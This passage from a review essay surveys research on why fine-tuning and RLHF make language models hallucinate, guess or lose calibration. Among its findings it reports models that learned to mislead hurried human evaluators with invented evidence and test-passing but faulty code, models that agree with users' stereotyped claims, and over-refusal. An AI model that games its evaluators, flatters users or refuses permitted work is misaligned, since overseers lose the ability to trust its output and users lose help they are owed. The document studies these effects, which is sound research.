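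Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already made a more general argument about imitation. Let $h$ be something that the writer of an answer knows and the model doesn't, such as the film's title. The best the model can do is match the average answer over all the possibilities:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking a title at random, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and then writing as if that title were certain. If the model gives the correct title, "Solo", a probability of 40%, a perfect imitator of the writer would name the wrong film 60% of the time and never express doubt, because the writer had none.

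This argument concerns questions the model could never answer. Fine-tuning might also make a model wrong about things it used to know. Researchers call both failures hallucination, but much of the evidence concerns the second.

### Known and unknown facts in short answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out what the model knew before they trained it, they put each question to PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, using ten different prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, which made 170 answers per question.

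They called a fact unknown if none of the model's 170 answers was right. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave answers including Louisiana and Texas, but the correct answer was Hubbard County. They sorted known facts into three groups by whether the model's most likely answer was right with every prompt, some prompts or none. About 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown, and 24% were in the best-known group.

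Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested the models on separate facts, so a model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. Most of the harm appeared late in training. At the best checkpoint, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the models had learned every training example, those trained with unknown facts did clearly worse than those trained without them.

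The timing makes sense because the models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best checkpoint, they had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. Suppose half the training facts are unknown. A model that has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones should score about 39.8%, and one that has learned everything should score 36.4%. The real model fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, a similar drop from a higher starting point.

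The next table comes from runs in which all the training facts belonged to one group. It gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How well the model knew the training facts | All test questions, best checkpoint | All test questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, best checkpoint | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
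| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Learning unknown facts made the model wrong about 40% of the facts it had known best. This goes beyond Schulman's prediction that a model will make up answers about subjects it never knew. The harm also spread to unrelated kinds of question, although the effect there was smaller (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

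The model did better when trained on facts it recalled some of the time than when trained only on the facts it knew best. This suggests that fine-tuning can also make inconsistently recalled facts easier to retrieve.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At the best checkpoint, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

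This study used one model and questions with very short answers. It also left out the other tasks that instruction data normally include.

### Text from better-informed sources

A larger model's answers are likely to include claims unknown to a smaller model, since larger models tend to have learned more facts. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B answer the same trivia questions. They kept each model's correct answers, replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trained one copy of the 7B model on each set of answers. If only the 13B model could answer a question, its answer became an unknown claim for the 7B copy trained on it.

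On about 17,500 new questions, the copy trained on its own answers averaged 704 wrong answers across training runs of one to five passes, while the copy trained on the larger model's answers averaged 1,491. Wee and Baghdadi regard this as confirming the hypothesis. However, the larger model's set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", so the second copy had less practice at declining. It attempted about 1,570 more questions on average, and about half of the additional answers were right. The result shows that the second copy guessed more readily, but either the unknown claims or the smaller number of "I don't know" examples could have caused this.

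The pilot study in *FLAME* used longer answers. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 other people. Some training biographies came from the model itself, and others came from the same model with access to retrieved documents, which made them considerably more accurate. FActScore is the share of separate factual claims in a long answer that a reference source supports.

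| Training given to Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own text | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieved text | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO favouring the more accurate of its own texts | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO favouring retrieved text over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

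Training on more accurate text produced a less accurate model, by 2.2 points with SFT and 18 points with DPO. A difference of 2.2 points is weak evidence with 183 test biographies. Lin and colleagues think accuracy was probably lower because the retrieved text contained information the model didn't have.

DPO may have had such a large effect for other reasons too. Every preferred biography came from retrieval and every rejected one from the model's memory, so training rewarded anything that distinguished the two. The resulting model wrote about 48 facts per biography instead of 37, but the number of correct facts fell slightly. It may simply have learned to add more detail, a tendency that rewards for length can also encourage. Lin and colleagues did not check which claims in the retrieved text were unknown to the model.

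### Varying the share of known claims in long answers

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did make that check in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in an instruction dataset into individual claims and estimated which ones Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, could recall. They then made three versions of the dataset in which all, half or none of the remaining factual claims were known to the model. Each version used the same prompts and had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals for lack of knowledge. The results below are for biographies of 500 people.

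| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The share of supported claims rose by 0.4 points when known claims increased from none to half, and by 12 points when they increased from half to all. A second test, on 500 people, places and other subjects, showed the same pattern, with 84.7% of claims supported in the first version, 78.7% in the second and 79.0% in the third.

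The gain in the upper half coincides with a jump in refusals. The model trained only on known claims refused to write 201 more biographies than the model for which half the training claims were known. It probably refused the obscure people about whom it would have made the most mistakes. The half-known model made about 22 claims per biography. If only 22% of its claims about those 201 people were supported, its score without them would be roughly 51.8%. Better judgement about when to answer could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the biographies themselves were no better.

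That effect would still be useful, and it fits Schulman's account. All three models saw the same number of refusals. The first model's training data was consistent with a rule of answering when it knew the facts and refusing when it didn't. The other two models' data broke this rule, because many of the answers asserted things the model didn't know. The first model made about 2,500 unsupported claims in total, compared with about 6,500 for the second, but it also made 37% fewer supported claims.

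The flat lower half is harder to explain. Perhaps a moderate number of unknown claims is enough to teach the model to guess, and adding more has little effect. Another possible explanation is that Becker and colleagues did not control the number of claims per answer. The version with no known claims had the shortest answers, and the model trained on it wrote about 19 claims per biography instead of 22. Shorter biographies tend to leave out details the model is more likely to get wrong, which could have hidden a further loss of accuracy.

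The share of known claims can't be the only influence on hallucination. About 79% of the factual claims in the original dataset were known, yet only 36.0% of the biography claims made by a model trained on it were supported, a lower share than for the model trained on the version with no known claims. The comparison is loose, because the original dataset is larger and none of its answers were replaced with refusals.

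### Checking what a model can recall

Becker and colleagues developed the claim check for their Recall Rewrite method. An auxiliary model, GPT-5 mini, splits a training answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that make sense without the original conversation. The pretrained model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer supports, contradicts or is unrelated to the claim.

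A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one. Suppose the claim is that a computer went on sale in 1982, and the model answers each question twice. It gives the right year both times for the first question, and one right year and one wrong year for the second. It gives the wrong year for the third and irrelevant answers to the last two. Two questions have a supporting answer and two have a contradicting one, so the claim passes. A wrong year for one more question would make it fail. Requiring support from two questions guards against a question that gives the answer away, and allowing up to two contradictions guards against vague questions.

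Finally, GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. The next table compares this method with other ways of preparing the same dataset, again using the 500 biographies.

| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
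| FLAME: the model's own answers to factual prompts | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite: the model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut: human answers without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite scored highest, but it refused half the biographies. Becker and colleagues say the result reflects a more cautious policy, and that its accuracy can't be compared with that of other methods at equal coverage. They also found that it refused some questions about well-known subjects.

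UNIT-cut is better evidence for the hypothesis. Unsupported claims fell by about a third, from roughly 9,000 to 6,100, while the number of supported claims stayed almost the same and refusals didn't increase, so selective refusal can't explain the drop. But the comparison is between whole methods, which may differ in more than the number of unknown claims.

FLAME's remedy did no better than ordinary SFT in this test by Becker and colleagues. It relies on the model knowing whatever it writes, but a pretrained model also hallucinates, and training on its mistakes may reinforce them. In the original study, the complete method raised the FActScore of Llama 2 70B by 5.6 points over standard training, but it included a DPO stage with a separate reward for accuracy, which Becker and colleagues did not test.

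Training on any of these rewritten datasets left general ability close to its level after ordinary SFT. Recall Rewrite lowered the average of four benchmarks from 69.8 to 68.9. The model trained on it lost 3 points on IFEval because it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

### A learned habit of guessing

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the model learns one stock response for everything unfamiliar. Since it has no useful knowledge about those examples, it can reduce the loss only by finding the single distribution of answers that suits them best as a group:

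$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal L\big(P,\, s_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. The distribution doesn't depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call it a blind guess. They expect a model to fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

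They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the training answers to unfamiliar questions. When the correct answers in multiple-choice training were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model spread its guesses evenly on unfamiliar test questions. When the unfamiliar training examples had only B and C as answers, its guesses shifted towards B and C. On trivia questions, training with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar examples made the model give that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of training examples had that answer regardless of familiarity, the model gave it about equally often on all questions.

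Reinforcement learning had the same effect through the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options then earns

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

on average. When abstaining cost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it learned to abstain.

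If this account is right, developers can keep unfamiliar questions in training if they change the answers or rewards attached to them. The "I don't know" experiment by Gekhman and colleagues supports this. But the account mainly concerns questions the model couldn't have answered anyway, so it doesn't obviously explain why a model would forget 40% of its best-known facts.

### Interference with stored facts

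Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts overwrite old ones when the two have similar internal representations. They first repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained no unknown facts.

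They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets were equally new to the model, and it learned both perfectly. With a million facts, training on the realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the identifiers cut it by no more than 4.

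With 10,000 facts of each type, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing with the names' similarity to real cities inside the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. Names that mixed realistic parts with random ones fell between the realistic and random sets. Those two sets should have done similar damage if any unknown fact taught the model to guess, or if the model were running out of storage space.

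The test may not fully rule out a habit of guessing. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it could learn one habit for identifiers and keep its old behaviour for real names. More realistic invented names make that separation harder.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$, and the model picks the answer with the highest score. A training step of size $\eta$ on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

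$$\delta_y = \eta\;\big(u_y\cdot(u_a - \bar u)\big)\,\big(k_j\cdot k_h\big)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects.

Suppose Italy's score as the answer for Milan is 0.4 higher than Greece's, and the product of the first two factors is 0.05 for Greece. If Bergadena has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan, learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.035. If Italy's score doesn't change, twelve such facts are enough to make the model answer that Milan is in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, it would take 160.

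In practice, the new facts involve many countries and their effects partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues derive a chance of forgetting that rises with $S$, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. This formula doesn't fit their measurements when the two experiments are compared. The average similarity to real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for realistic names, which puts $S$ at about 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names. By the formula, the identifiers should have done more harm, but they did less. The similarity they measured, at the model's last layer, is probably not the overlap that determines forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative and use it only to predict which kinds of name do more damage.

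This account suggests two remedies. If the model needs to learn the new facts, developers can use self-distillation. They train the model briefly on known facts, freeze a copy, and then train on the new facts while penalising differences between the model's output probabilities and the copy's. This cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. If the model doesn't need the new facts, developers can train only the attention layers. The model then learned the format of the task but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other known facts ended at 93.1%.

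Both remedies also helped with Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. After ordinary SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level in any run. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points when only attention was trained. However, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its level before training.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found interference in small models they trained from scratch on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. They reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network with no attention layers, which suggests that the interference arises in the MLP blocks, where models are thought to store many facts. Mixing the old biographies back in helped the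 model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

The timing differs from that in the other studies. Zucchet and colleagues saw the collapse before the model had learned much about the new people, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found little harm until their model had learned the new facts. One possible reason is that Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned only on new people, with no known facts mixed in.

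### Attention drawn away from names

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the attention layers, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. A model has to use the name to answer "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" Dang and colleagues suggest that learning unknown facts makes the model rely more on the rest of the question, so it gives a plausible major that someone else studied.

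In one experiment, researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and gave Qwen2.5-1.5B additional pretraining on the facts for 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. When the fine-tuning facts about one attribute were all absent from the pretraining data, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for other people who were in the pretraining data, after only three passes through the fine-tuning data.

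The damage depended on how the unknown facts were distributed. Replacing a small share of the facts about majors with unknown ones did little harm if the known facts about majors stayed in the training set. The same number of unknown facts did much more harm when those known facts were removed. Studies differ on how the damage grows with the share of unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship, Becker and colleagues found no further loss once half the claims were unknown, and Dang and colleagues found the sharpest fall when unknown facts came to dominate. The tasks and models differ too much to say which pattern is typical.

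Errors spread mainly through shared wording. When Dang and colleagues rewrote a task to use similar words for a different purpose, training on unknown facts in the original task lowered accuracy on the rewritten one by 16.6%. When they kept the meaning but changed the words, accuracy fell by 6.7%.

Attention to names declined along with accuracy, but that correlation doesn't show which caused the other. Dang and colleagues therefore penalized changes in the attention layers' output, which reduced the errors. On real-world questions, however, the model made fewer mistakes with the penalty even though its attention to names fell further than without it, so something other than attention to names must have improved those answers.

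A remedy called KnownPatch moves known facts to the end of training. With 20% known facts in the final stage, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same facts through the training data helped less. KnownPatch also worked for attributes that the final stage didn't cover, so the model wasn't just relearning what it had forgotten.

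### How the explanations fit together

| Proposed mechanism | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of guessing (Kang and colleagues) | Answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the training answers to unfamiliar questions | Change those answers to "I don't know", or stop penalising abstention |
| Interference (Kaplan and colleagues; Zucchet and colleagues) | The model forgets known facts that resemble the new ones | Self-distillation, or training only the attention layers |
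| Weaker attention to names (Dang and colleagues) | Errors rise as attention to names falls, and spread to questions with similar wording | Finish training on known facts |

Guessing and interference can both be true explanations, since they account for different errors. The experiments by Kang and colleagues show convincingly that training examples shape what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. Interference better explains why a model that once located Milan correctly now gets it wrong.

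The evidence that attention is a root cause is weaker. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed very stable while knowledge collapsed. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the MLP blocks, with the attention weights frozen, caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. So the damage doesn't require changes to the attention weights, but attention could still be a cause, because frozen weights can produce different attention patterns when their inputs change.

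None of these experiments trained on safety data. Their training sets contained trivia, biographies, invented places and general instructions, and the refusals were admissions of ignorance, not responses to harmful requests. The results apply to safety fine-tuning only to the extent that safety answers contain claims the model doesn't know, and a short refusal may contain none.

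## How preference training changes truthfulness and confidence

Preference training can make a model state more falsehoods even if its data contain no unfamiliar facts. People who rate answers can't check everything, and they tend to like answers that are long, confident and agreeable. The reward model learns these preferences from their ratings, and the language model then learns to give answers like these.

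### What raters reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which raters overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering. Even a mild preference for such answers can change a model substantially. For example, a reward model might score any confident answer one point above "I'm not sure", whether or not the answer is right. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 if $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that admitted uncertainty half the time would then do so only 12% of the time, although it knows no more than before.

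A preference for longer answers also adds false claims. If 80% of a model's claims are true, lengthening an answer from 10 claims to 20 raises the number of false ones from two to four. The real increase may be larger, because the extra claims are often details the model knows less well. In *FLAME*'s DPO run, biographies grew longer but contained fewer correct facts, which fits this pattern. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding wordiness and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrication.

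Models can also learn to agree with the user. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences that Bai and colleagues had collected, then asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about groups of people. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%. The researchers suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to go along with whatever a user claims. But most of the increase came during SFT, before any preference training, so the models may have learned to agree just by imitating agreeable answers.

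### Why guessing pays

Automatic grading can reward bluffing even more directly than human raters do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

If a grader awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about three points and gives about 997 false birthdays.

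Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains some made-up information. They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, $t$, in each question and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

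$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much hallucination benchmark grading has caused. The reward experiment by Kang and colleagues supports the mechanism, because their model guessed when abstaining was penalized and abstained when it wasn't.

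### Wrong answers that convince people

The study by Wen and colleagues is two years old and used models with 7 billion weights, but it tested the effect on real people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The study compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

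The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. The other came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, using an average of 2.4 simple tests.

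The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
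|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than random guessing. After RLHF, the question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

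The evaluators had only three minutes, which is too short to read all of a 5,000-token passage. A passage of that length has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The results therefore apply best to hurried evaluators, although many companies do collect feedback from people who spend very little time on each answer. The evaluators spent about as long on answers from either model, so effort doesn't explain the difference between the models.

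In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and people were far less likely to accept the wrong answers that remained. The harm therefore came from the gap between what the reward measured and what was true, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets about 70% of questions right when it is 70% confident. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

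$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

Unlike pretraining, rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage good calibration. Suppose A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. The average pretraining loss is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q$ is 0.7. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer, its average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$. That is 0.58 when $q$ is 0.7 and rises to 0.70 when $q$ is 1. The reward therefore pushes the model to choose A every time, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

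OpenAI reported a loss of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, researchers compared the probability that the model gave to each of the options A to D with how often that option was right. The two generally matched before post-training and matched much less well afterward. The pretrained and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so training had evidently changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

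More recent open models show the same weakness. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested three repairs on DPO-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu and Olmo2-7B, and all three improved calibration. One repair, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's answer scores by a single number. With two options and a divisor of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The options stay in the same order, so the model still picks the same answers. Because the same divisor applies to every answer, this method can help only if the model is mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident. Further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration worked better than temperature scaling.

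Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that alignment systematically worsens calibration. They write that no major model release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is in leading models. They also treat over-refusal as a calibration error, in which a model overestimates the chance that a request is harmful. If so, safety data could distort a model's confidence that a request is harmful without affecting its confidence about facts. Their position paper draws on other people's experiments, and they present their framework as a way to diagnose failures, without claiming that miscalibration is the root cause.

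Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. A model that gives each of 365 possible birthdays the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to pick one, it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version of this for pretrained models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid those errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer be calibrated in the sense the proof uses. A model could therefore become more honest while becoming less calibrated, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

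### Tests of common misconceptions

Much of the evidence that preference training improves truthfulness comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories. The questions have false answers that sound right because people often repeat them. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the tempting wrong answer is the proverb that you can't.

Results on this test are mixed. Li and colleagues used its multiple-choice version on small models, with 1.4 to 7 billion weights, and accuracy fell by an average of 25%. Guessing among four or five options scores 20% to 25%, so the 25% is probably a relative fall from a low starting score. SFT caused most of the fall, as it did with agreement. The preferred answers that the models imitated came from an older language model, so the fall may be due more to mediocre examples than to the use of a reward.

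GPT-4, by contrast, improved on TruthfulQA after RLHF. The pretrained version was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF version was far ahead. This is one of the best-known gains in truthfulness, and it appears in the same report that describes GPT-4's loss of calibration. OpenAI notes that it did not check whether any of the test questions had appeared in the RLHF data.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, also found gains, and their method shows how the scores change with the strength of preference training. They first gave pretrained models SFT on conversations. They then added one extra layer at the bottom of the network and trained only that layer with DPO, on general preference data that covers honesty as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. When the model writes, it combines the scores for each next token with and without the layer:

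$$h = \lambda\, h_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{SFT}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the SFT model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the model trained with DPO. Values above 1 exaggerate the change DPO made, without more training. If DPO raised a token's score from 1.0 to 1.5, setting $\lambda$ to 2 raises it to 2.0.

| Model and strength | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
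| Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 0 | 56.37 | 82.22 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 1 | 58.44 | 72.71 | 70.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 2 | 61.05 | 65.50 | 69.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, λ = 0 | 54.29 | 57.01 | 59.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, λ = 1 | 56.90 | 60.65 | 59.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, λ = 2 | 61.07 | 54.74 | 60.01 |

DPO itself raised TruthfulQA scores modestly, by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. With 817 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 1.7 points. But both models' scores rose at every step as the researchers increased $\lambda$, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In mathematics, Qwen lost nearly 10 points at $\lambda = 1$, while Llama gained almost 4 and lost points only at higher settings.

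### Why misconceptions and invented facts can move apart

A model can score higher on TruthfulQA without inventing fewer obscure facts. Preference training makes some of the answers a model can already give more likely, and it can favour true answers only if they receive a higher reward than false ones.

Suppose a model answers the question about the old dog with the proverb 60% of the time and correctly 40% of the time. Raters know the proverb is false, so the reward model scores the correct answer one point higher. With $\beta$ at 0.5 again, training raises the correct answer's share to 83%. Now suppose someone asks the same model for an obscure chemist's birthday. The raters can't tell which date is right, so every date gets the same reward, and training doesn't favor the right one over the others. If the raters also prefer a date to "I don't know", the model will give a date more often,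 so the same round of training would reduce misconceptions and increase invented birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish common misconceptions from arbitrary facts. They accept that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which models pick up from errors in their training text. But if a model is missing an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, nothing else it has learned helps it work out the answer. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is also a poor test of whether a model admits ignorance, since the task is to pick an answer.

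*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) still describes the effect of RLHF on hallucination as debated. It cites the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that training with human feedback improved truthfulness on several tests, but also the concern that reward models are imperfect guides to truth. Part of the disagreement may come from treating different kinds of error as one. The paper's own test adds another kind, in which a model has the facts but fails to use them. The model must choose between two similar scientists when a single detail rules one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and many of the errors came from models that had correctly answered separate questions about that detail for both scientists.

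### How often models guess

In their position paper on calibration, Hu and colleagues cite results, including Google's for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, in which frontier models answered only about half of the questions on SimpleQA correctly. These scores don't show how often the models gave a false answer instead of admitting ignorance, because accuracy treats the two alike. Hu and colleagues add that every model in the original SimpleQA study was overconfident relative to its accuracy.

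Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. On the rest, one guesses 60% of the time and the other 5%. The first gives false answers to 24% of all questions and the second to 2%, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers would give them the same score. The guessing rate is also insufficient by itself, because a model could reduce it to zero by declining every question, including those it could have answered.

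Comparing finished models from different companies can't show whether safety training makes them guess more, because the models also differ in size and pretraining data, and probably in how their training rewards declining to answer. To measure this effect, a developer would have to run the same test on one model before and after safety training, and count correct answers as well as guesses.

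## Whether safety data itself produces false or misleading output

Safety training is unlikely to teach a model false facts when every target answer is a short refusal, because short refusals contain almost no facts. Detailed safe answers could teach false facts, but none of the studies cited so far has tested this. The best evidence of harm from safety data concerns models misreporting documents that make harmful claims, which is a different problem from learning false facts. Most of this misreporting remained when researchers removed the safety data.

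### Facts in short refusals and detailed safe answers

According to the unknown-claims hypothesis, a model learns to guess when its training answers state facts it couldn't recall, so the number of facts in an answer matters. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a guideline for OpenAI's assistant under which refusals "should typically be kept to a sentence" containing a brief apology and statement of inability. A model can learn to write that sentence without knowing anything about the subject of the request.

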